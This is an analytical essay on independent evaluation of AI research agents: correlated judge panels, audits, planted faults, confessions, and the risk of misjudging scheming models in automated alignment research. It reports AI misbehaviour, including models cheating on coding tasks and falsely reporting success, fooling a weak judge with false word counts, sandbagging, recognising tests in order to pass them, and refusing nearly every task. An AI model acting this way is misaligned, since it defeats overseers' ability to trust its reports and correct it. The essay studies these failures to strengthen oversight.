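The judge looks at the training curves, labelled A and B, and notices that one run was briefly unstable. The run finished, so it counts under the registered rule. The program calculates an average gain of 1.78 points across the five gains and records that the event did not occur. The registry publishes this result, and the agent receives a Brier score of 0.64.

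If the agent still believes that the instability hid a real effect, it can register another experiment with a different exclusion rule, but it can't count this one as a success.

Sometimes the plan is wrong. Suppose the executor discovers halfway through that the scoring program marks correct fractions as errors. The record-keeper adds the correction, with the time and the reason, and the program rescores every run of both recipes. Readers can see the accuracies from before and after the change and decide whether it was fair.

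### Money, delay and lost flexibility

Human time is likely to account for most of the added cost of separating these roles. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. If separation adds two agent-hours to each experiment, plus 15 minutes for a person to set the threshold, the agents cost $8 and the person costs $37.50. Over 150 experiments the total is $6,825, including $5,625 for the person.

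A laboratory can avoid most case-by-case decisions by setting one rule for a whole series of experiments. In the AAR system, people chose the benchmarks and limits in advance, and the agents then proposed 1,601 methods without a new human decision for each.

Repeating every experiment would also roughly double the computing bill. The clean reruns in rTaste almost always agreed with the executors' results, which suggests that rerunning a random sample would often be enough. But the executors in rTaste had no stake in the forecasts, and a laboratory whose executors do have a stake should check more often.

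Waiting for approval can take longer than running the experiment. A 30-minute training run that waits overnight for a person's signature takes more than half a day, and an agent that fixes five bugs one at a time needs five more approvals. Models can review code at any hour, so they are well suited to routine checks. People could then concentrate on amendments and a random sample of the models' approvals.

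The loss of flexibility is harder to estimate. Vaccaro accepts that strict adherence to a plan will sometimes make researchers report an analysis they now consider poor. The template allows departures if researchers disclose and justify them. Requiring agents to keep strictly to their assigned method would also have ruled out the most successful of Shin's three runs.

Separation can also hurt a good idea, because an executor that knows less than the proposer may implement it badly. The two could exchange written questions, and the record-keeper could save the exchange and remove any mention of the forecast.

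Full separation is probably worthwhile only for results that somebody will rely on. Agents could explore freely while the evaluator logs each attempt, then register an experiment when they want to make a claim. The registered experiment should use test data that none of the logged attempts used.

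## Whether a second judge is independent, and what it is rewarded for

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent and gains nothing from a particular answer. A model from another company may have no stake in the result but misread the data the same way the agent did, and a person who sees the mistake may have a reason to overlook it.

### How many judges a panel is worth

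Suppose *k* judges score the same claims, their errors are about the same size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of their scores is then as precise as the average of

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent scores. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

A larger panel can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and the correlation between their errors may not reveal one. Correlation measures whether the errors rise and fall together, so it doesn't detect a constant error of 5 points.

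*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. Five of them would have counted as about 2.0.

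The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, their label was wrong for 29. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method could use the correct answers.

Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, and deliberately included sentence pairs on which they had disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But the panel's effective number of independent judges was also only 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies. Human annotators of the sentence pairs were less alike, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets.

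### Models that make the same mistakes

The pattern extends beyond one panel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did, so tempting answers can't explain all of the agreement.

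More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with another measure of similarity. If the trend has continued, a second model is least likely to catch the mistakes that today's best models still make.

It might seem to follow that a laboratory should choose the judge that differs most from its research agent. But a judge can be different and bad. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors correlate at *r*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

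*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36. A false claim then has a 9.8% chance of passing both judges. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models within a family and across families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. The measured benefit of using judges from different families was even smaller than in the example. Two judges from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two judges from different families. With a second type of classifier the order reversed, with 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

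They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Each judge sees a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. In the training example, a laboratory could ask separately whether the new recipe gained at least 2 points and whether it gained less than 2. The test misses judges who get both questions wrong, because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one is consistent.

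### Preference for related models

A judge from the agent's own model family may also prefer its work, much as some models prefer their own. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. A family's answers won 55.1% of the support from that family's judge and 48.3% from the other judges, a difference of 6.7 points before rounding. All four families showed the effect, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on the same answers. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge removed about three-fifths of the effect, so familiarity with a family's style may explain much of it.

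*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) checked nine judges against human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT and Claude judges gave extra credit to related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues, using a newer Llama and a different format, did find the bias in Llama, but at 3.4 points it was the smallest among the four models they tested. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that some related models also favoured one another's image captions, possibly because they shared components and training data. Combining several judges reduced the bias.

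Company names are only a rough guide to which models are alike. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

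This preference matters most when two results are close. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that it matters less when an agent learns to exploit its judge. They trained small language models against judges called reward models, which score replies during training. A reward model scored replies from related models 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, but related models were no better than others at learning to raise their scores without improving. When the researchers selected the best of 64 replies instead, the amount of data the judge was trained on mattered far more. About 42% of the apparent improvement was false with judges trained on 5,000 comparisons, and 17% with judges trained on 80,000.

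A laboratory choosing a second judge should first test how accurate each candidate is on the agent's kind of work. If several do about equally well, it should prefer an unrelated model.

| Second judge | What it removes | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance of the same model | The influence of the earlier conversation | The model's misunderstandings and its preference for its own style | Reading the registration and logs again |
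| Another model from the same developer | Some mistakes specific to the first model | Family bias and the developer's interest | About the same, though a cheaper model may judge worse |
| Another developer's model | Family bias and the first developer's interest | Mistakes that most models share | Model fees, and unpublished work leaves the laboratory |
| Program | Bias and interest in applying a fixed rule | Bugs and a badly chosen rule | Little to run, but someone must write and check it |
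| Person | Many of the mistakes that models share | Human error, fatigue and personal interest | $37.50 for 15 minutes at the $150 an hour mentioned earlier |

The studies behind this table mostly tested short questions and chatbot replies, so its entries on research verdicts are partly inferred. Human judges are also far from perfect. Awuni and colleagues dropped one of their three annotators for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

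### How a judge acquires an interest

Training can bias a judge even when it is a different model from the research agent whose work it grades. If a developer trains the two together and rewards both for each accepted paper, the judge will become more lenient.

The judge's developer can also have an interest in the result. A company that sells a safety method wants it to pass, and the company's staff choose the judge's version, prompt and passing mark. Using a competitor's model doesn't ensure neutrality if the company still makes those choices. A competitor that runs the whole evaluation may want the method to fail.

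Even an honest judge can serve the interests of someone who chose it for its leniency. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study similarly cited the most favorable of several AI reviews.

Choosing judges because they agree with one another is a subtler way of rewarding agreement instead of accuracy. If a laboratory dropped GPT-5.4 from Ravideshik and Kejriwal's three reviewers for disagreeing with Gemini and Claude, the remaining panel would agree more, but the laboratory wouldn't know whether it had kept the better judges. The formula for the effective number of judges requires the correlation between their errors. The correlation between Gemini's and Claude's scores can't be used instead, because two perfect judges would also agree.

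### Paying for accuracy

The most direct remedy is to reward the judge for being right. The judge states the probability that a careful later check will confirm the claim. After the check, the laboratory scores that probability with a proper scoring rule, so the judge earns no extra reward for favoring "yes" over "no".

The laboratory has to choose which claims to check without looking at the judge's verdicts. If it checks only the accepted claims, a judge can avoid a bad score by rejecting everything doubtful. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be by simulating an ideal reward-maximiser that reports how much each factor influenced an answer. When the chance of an audit depended on what the simulated agent reported, the agent reported no influence for 37% of the factors. When the audits ignored its reports, it reported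 every factor truthfully. Giving such audits a 10% weight was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful. Real language models adapted much less when they weren't shown the reward table.

Some claims will never be checked later. Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty even for these, by rewarding a judge when its answer helps to predict another judge's answer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that judge B will call a training run defective. After reading judge A's verdict, the observer raises this to 80%, and B does call it defective. A's reward is log(0.8) − log(0.5), or about 0.47. A judge that always answers "fine" gets a reward of zero, because its answer gives the observer no reason to change the estimate.

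In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used this method to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately made deceptive. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, although the observer that supplied the reward had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

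The theory behind the method assumes either that the participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, or that there are many participants with varied beliefs. Under either assumption, no participant gains by lying if the others answer honestly. But "honest" here means reporting what one believes, which may be wrong. If A and B misread the metric in the same way, A earns a high reward because its mistaken verdict predicts B's very well. Peer prediction can weaken a judge's interest in a particular answer, but it can't correct an error that the judges share.

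### Random audits

An audit is a careful recheck of a few verdicts, with a penalty for false ones. In the simplest model it deters a dishonest judge when

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain.

Suppose an agent judging its own forecast predicted success with 80% confidence, and the experiment failed. Recording a success would improve its Brier score by 0.60. The laboratory audits 10% of verdicts and detects 80% of the false ones it audits, so a false verdict has an 8% chance of detection. The penalty must exceed 0.60/0.08 = 7.5, in the same units as the score, to outweigh the gain. A penalty of 10 is enough, but if the laboratory detected only 50% of the false verdicts it audited, the expected penalty would be 0.5, less than the 0.60 gained by lying.

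The condition leaves out false alarms. If the auditors also wrongly flag 30% of the correct verdicts they check, an honest judge risks a penalty too, and lying raises the chance of a penalty by only 5 percentage points instead of 8. The penalty would then have to exceed 12. These error rates are realistic because they are close to what Luo and colleagues measured for a model with access to logs and code.

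In this model, a rare, heavy penalty works as well as a frequent, light one if the audit rate multiplied by the penalty is the same. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small chatbot in training. They occasionally replaced its usual reward with one from a better judge and penalized the chatbot if the usual reward was much higher than it deserved. The penalty was 50 units when they audited 2% of replies, 20 units at 5% and 5 units at 20%, so the expected penalty for an over-rewarded reply was always 1 unit.

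Frequent audits with light fines worked better than rare audits with heavy ones. Outside judges preferred the final model's replies to the original model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with rare audits and 71.4% with frequent ones. One likely reason is that a single enormous fine dominates a training step and teaches the model little about how to improve. A model in training also responds only to fines it receives, whereas the formula assumes someone who knows the odds of being audited.

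Random audits helped about as much per audit as audits aimed at suspicious replies. Targeted audits gave the model a threshold to stay under, and slightly more replies than expected fell just below it, though this could be chance. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote chatbot replies. Nobody has run the same test on models that judge experiments, so the formula is still mostly theory for those models.

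### Planted cases

Audits take a lot of work because somebody has to determine the right verdict. The laboratory already knows the right verdict for planted cases. It takes experiments whose outcomes are settled, adds a fault to some of them, and mixes them into the judge's ordinary work. If a judge passes 80% of false claims, it will almost certainly pass some of twenty planted ones. Even a judge that passes only 20% of false claims has a 99% chance of passing at least one of the twenty.

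Measuring the error rate precisely takes more cases. A judge that misses four faults in twenty could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The rTaste auditors caught eight out of ten, so their true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used this method on people. They added deliberately damaged answers to their annotators' work, removed annotators who repeatedly missed them, and had others redo the removed annotators' ratings. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies the idea to panels of models, using corrupted factual claims to find errors that the whole panel misses. It then sends risky accepted claims to a checker that consults evidence. This is a sensible response to correlated errors, because planted cases can reveal a shared mistake that a vote would hide.

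A test with planted faults may overstate how well a judge performs, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a judge that recognises a planted case can be strict just for the test. Using faults from the agent's own past work, with their original logs, should make the cases harder to recognise.

### An opposing reviewer

Some researchers propose adding an opposing reviewer that is rewarded for finding real faults in the author's work. This reviewer also has a stake in the verdict, and without a penalty for false alarms it will object to everything.

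A reviewer also has less reason to inspect work when the author makes few faults. In a simple model from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer earns a reward for catching a fault, loses a smaller amount for each inspection and loses a further amount if the work was sound. If these amounts are 1, 0.1 and 0.2, inspecting is worthwhile only when more than 25% of the work is faulty. Heavier penalties for the author make the problem worse, because the author makes fewer faults and the reviewer stops inspecting, after which the author can start again without being caught. Raising the reward for a catch to 10 lowers the threshold to about 3%. Planting faults should also help, because it gives the reviewer something to find even when the author is honest.

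Agarwal and colleagues found no fixed set of rewards that kept both sides at the best outcome in this model, so they adjusted the rewards automatically during training. They tested this on two models based on Qwen2.5-7B, one that wrote programs and one that checked them. The method reduced hallucinated solutions by up to 52% compared with the best alternative. When they trained only the model that wrote programs, it learned to decline nearly every task.

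The result is encouraging, but it concerns programs, and tests can settle whether a program is right. If a reviewer objects that one test set can't support a claim about mathematical reasoning, another judge with no stake in the outcome still has to decide whether the objection is fair.

### Confessions

An agent may have information about its own work that an outside judge would have trouble finding, such as which runs it discarded. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get this information from the agent. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, a system message prompted it to write a separate report listing the instructions it should have followed, explaining whether it had followed each one, and noting any uncertainties.

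A separate reward model scored the report only for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model should usually find it easier to confess honestly than to fool the judge of its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task's judge with a fake solution, so that the fake earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but a model that admits it can point to the exact lines that fooled the test. If the confession's judge accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward on average than denial.

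OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have left about 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to the model not realising that it had done anything wrong. Confessions are therefore better suited to an agent with a motive to misreport than to a mistaken one, because an agent that misread a metric will sincerely report that all is well.

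Barak and colleagues report one result that got worse with training. When the model had deliberately given wrong answers to avoid scoring above a limit, it often admitted that the answers were wrong but not why. They also note that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and leave out what nobody thought to ask. The argument that honesty is easier may also weaken as models become more capable. A judge can check an admission by looking at the part of the work it identifies, but checking a claim that nothing went wrong means inspecting all the work, and a capable model may know which false assurances the judge will accept.

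Asking for a report may not be enough. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a structured self-report requested in the prompt, without special training, mirrored the answer it came with. Admissions can also be unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training alters the same weights the model uses for its main task, so it puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model does that task.

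A research laboratory could ask its agent to list every excluded run, earlier attempt and departure from the registration, then compare the list with the logs. To preserve the agent's incentive to confess, the laboratory would have to correct the public record without lowering the agent's training reward. The agent would still be rewarded for the original misconduct, so the laboratory would still need audits to discourage it.

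### When outside events settle the verdict

In a live forecasting tournament, nobody involved in making a forecast decides whether it came true. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a company's entry in a summer tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, where its agent was first of 163 bots. One question asked how much norovirus US wastewater would contain on August 1, 2026. The agent couldn't influence the answer, and it committed to a forecast before anybody knew what the answer would be.

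The account comes from a company that sells its forecaster, but the organisers keep the ranking, so the company can't easily skew it. Testing this way is slow, because a season has a few hundred questions and their answers arrive over months. FutureSearch therefore does most of its development on 1,907 past questions, with a search engine that shows the agent only pages from before each answer was known. One complete run takes hours and costs about $2,000.

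The larger number of questions matters because good forecasters' scores differ so little. On 1,810 shared questions, FutureSearch's agent beat the best single-model agent by 0.010 on a Brier-like score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. With 300 questions the margin would be about 0.007, and with 50 it would be about 0.018, too wide to detect the lead. FutureSearch acknowledges that it could overfit to the past questions, so it treats the live tournaments as the real test.

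FutureSearch suggests that the same approach would work for research, but most research claims have no equivalent of the wastewater report. Somebody has to pay to train five models with each recipe, and the laboratory that pays usually has a stake in the result. A claim such as "ordering problems by difficulty improves mathematical reasoning" also has no date on which it will be settled. Replaying the past works only for experiments that somebody has already run.

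In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi had five versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, with personas such as a sceptic and an optimist, estimate the chances that 17 claims from a research agent were true. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.177, which Takagi compares with 0.25 for always saying 50%. But most of the claims counted as true, so always stating the base rate would have scored roughly 0.2. Some claims also had no outside answer and counted as true only because the research agent was at least 70% confident in them. For those claims, the forecasters were partly predicting the agent's opinion.

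A laboratory can get an outside answer on some of its agent's claims by paying another team to replicate them. The agent would have to restate each claim as an event, for example that the other team, using its own small model and a new set of problems, will measure a gain of at least 2 points by a given date. If the laboratory picks the claims at random after the agent has registered its forecasts, the agent can't know in advance which ones the other team will test.

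## How much of alignment research an outside scorer can check

If an agent wrongly concludes that ordering problems by difficulty helps a small model, the mistake wastes some computing time, and someone discovers it when they use the method. Mistakes in alignment research can be much harder to undo. An agent may have to assess evidence about the model that will replace it, and if it wrongly judges that model favourably, people may not find out until after they have deployed it.

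In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could happen even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. They start from a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Agents and people gather evidence on whether the next model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the laboratory deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor, so one wrong assessment could put a scheming model in that role.

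### How honest work can produce a misleading assessment

How much an outside scorer can check depends largely on the kind of task. A crisp task has clear criteria, so experts agree on whether the result is right, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, although they had no good evidence for it.

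Alignment research involves many such tasks because nobody can directly measure what it is trying to achieve. A laboratory can't put a model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so researchers use proxies such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately made to misbehave. An outside program can score many of these proxies, but somebody still has to judge what the score implies about a more capable model in real use.

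Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error, because the evidence that they are wrong may be a harmful act by a deployed model. Physicists, by contrast, gave up the aether after experiments contradicted it. Their argument is persuasive for rare and catastrophic behaviour, but less so for sycophancy, which users can notice and developers can then reduce.

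Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human researchers' errors, partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. If training then removes exactly the errors they caught, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain, and on similar work the reviewers will catch only about 28% of them. The agent's work has improved, but a clean review is now weaker evidence that it contains no errors.

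Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, so it doesn't show how often any of this will happen. It cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

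### Ten results that share one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. They give no figures for how large the resulting error could be.

Before any testing, a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. The model then passes ten tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes. The tests all rely on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from real use. If that is true, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. But there is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case a scheming model recognises every test and passes them all.

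A scheming model's chance of passing any one test is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If the laboratory treats the ten results as independent, it calculates the chance of ten passes as 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. The probability that the model is scheming then appears to be

(0.2 × 0.0025)/(0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%.

But the assumption is either true for all ten tests or false for all ten. A scheming model's real chance of passing them all is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, so the probability that the model is scheming is

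(0.2 × 0.101)/(0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%.

The risk is about 1 in 41, but the laboratory thinks it is about 1 in 1,600. An outside scorer could rerun all ten tests and confirm every result without finding this error.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help, just as extra judges add little to a panel whose members tend to make the same errors. Another 90 passes would lower the probability that the model is scheming only from 2.46% to 2.44%. A single test that didn't depend on the assumption, and that a scheming model would pass half the time, would lower it to about 1.2%. A laboratory should therefore value a different kind of evidence more than another result of the same kind.

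Agents may be especially likely to produce similar results. In its August study of automated alignment researchers, Anthropic found that 98% of the methods its agents proposed against sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that technique has a hidden weakness, nearly all of those methods probably share it.

The calculation is easy only because the example states the assumption and its chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues say that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that map which pieces of evidence depend on one another, may help. But somebody has to notice a shared assumption before adding it to the diagram. Having an agent pick out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would have to trust its choice.

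### The case for relying on measurements

Anthropic's researchers are more optimistic. They agree that the success of alignment research as a whole is very hard to measure, but say that benchmarks and auditing tools already measure common failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Once a failure can be scored, agents can try far more remedies than people can, and in the August study their methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had not seen. Anthropic's summary compares the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise methods. On deception, six people closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and the agents closed 85%. The people could not revise their methods after seeing a score, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

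If agents can supply plenty of ideas, people can spend more time designing evaluations. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, argues that the bottleneck in AI self-improvement is now "the exam". One better evaluation could redirect the work of every agent that uses it. Outsiders can also inspect a public benchmark and show where it fails, which they can't do with a researcher's intuition.

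This approach doesn't require anyone to define alignment completely. A laboratory that measures and reduces ten known failures has probably made its model safer, even if it has missed an eleventh. If people did all the research themselves, they would still have to make fuzzy judgements about what their results mean, and they might have less evidence to go on.

Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It also acknowledges that the researchers checked only a few general capabilities, so the methods may have damaged others, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

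The two groups disagree less about current models than about whether a good score will remain good evidence as models become more capable. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Bowkis and colleagues also observe that current models often state their intentions.

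A shift from ideas to evaluations would also support part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because deciding whether a benchmark measures deception is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. If agents also begin to design the benchmarks, a flaw in one benchmark will affect all the research that optimises against it.

### Which verdicts can go to an outsider

Some parts of alignment research are much easier to check from outside than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular systems. Cotton-Barratt uses this division to decide which kinds to automate, but it also helps to sort verdicts by how easily an outsider can check them. The examples in the table are invented.

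| Type of work | Verdict an outsider can check | Verdict that still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research, which designs and runs experiments towards a given aim | Whether a method raised an honesty score by 5 points on hidden questions | Whether the result will hold for a much more capable model |
| Conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it | Whether a formal argument follows from its premises | Whether the honesty score measures honesty |
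| Direct work, which makes a particular system more aligned | Whether the training data contain the examples that the developer listed | Whether the system is safe to deploy |

Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. In Anthropic's August system, the evaluator could give independent scores because people had done this part, deciding what to score, before the agents started.

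Empirical alignment research needs nearly the same skills as ordinary AI development, so Cotton-Barratt expects agents to become good at it without special effort. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. If labs get a lot of automated empirical work first, people will more urgently need to specify which metrics the agents should improve.

Direct work includes auditing training data and monitoring a system while it trains. An outsider can test such a monitor by planting faults for it to find. Cotton-Barratt also imagines an extreme form of self-grading, in which an AI system that already cares about being aligned reflects on each change to itself and tries to become more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks this might make full use of the system's intelligence, but warns that it would be hard to be confident the system was aligned enough at the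 start. An outsider could test the system before and after each change, but only with proxies for alignment.

### Whether models can judge safety proposals

Even when a verdict needs judgement, a laboratory might have a second model make it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in August, tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

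Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the preference 77% of the time.

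The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 did best. If 19 models had guessed on 92 unrelated pairs, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result could be luck. But its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, and it rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Reversing the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but models often did when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Combined with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed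 the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is bad at choosing research, because nobody ran the proposed projects to see which ones succeeded. The benchmark measures agreement with ten people, so a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The human figure of 77% also comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for having a clear winner.

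The 53% may matter more for outside scoring. Replacing the agent with an independent expert removes the agent's interest in the verdict, but a second expert might well reach the opposite one. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle these. Another 21% came from weighting importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which experiments can't resolve.

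Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train better judgement. One is to train agents to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that the skill carries over to predicting whether a model will scheme. A laboratory can score the predictions from outside, but it can't directly check whether the skill has carried over. The other is to break a judgement into smaller questions that people can answer more reliably, for instance by having two agents debate it. Existing methods don't combine the answers well when those answers share assumptions.

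They also propose tests with known answers. A laboratory could give agents the records of a research project that finished after their training data ended, then compare the agents' conclusions with what the researchers found. It could also ask one team to hide errors in a collection of papers and another to find them.

### Laboratories' measures of their own automation

Laboratories grade themselves on how much of their research AI already does. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It relied on its own measurements to decide that it had met the goal.

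Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Its estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August came from Claude models that investigated and rated the work. Using a separate model for the ratings may reduce self-attribution bias, but two Claude models may share a generous standard for "leading" a task.

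Anthropic could have an interest in a high figure, which helps advertise its product, or in a low one, which makes the risks of automation look smaller. Outside evaluators could check the estimate by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 200 tasks, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large bias and far smaller than the reported rise from under 1% in February.

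OpenAI's 46% success rate for October is also an estimate, and it averages tasks with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports 79% for checking training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models. If researchers assign more of the easier work, the average will rise even if the agents don't improve.

An AI classifier decided which tasks counted as successes in OpenAI's September statement. If a similar classifier graded the October tasks and passed 10% of the failures, the true success rate would be 40% instead of 46%. The rate for March would be about 14% instead of 23%. Constant leniency would therefore make the agents look better than they are but make their improvement look slower.

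### What outside auditors have reached so far

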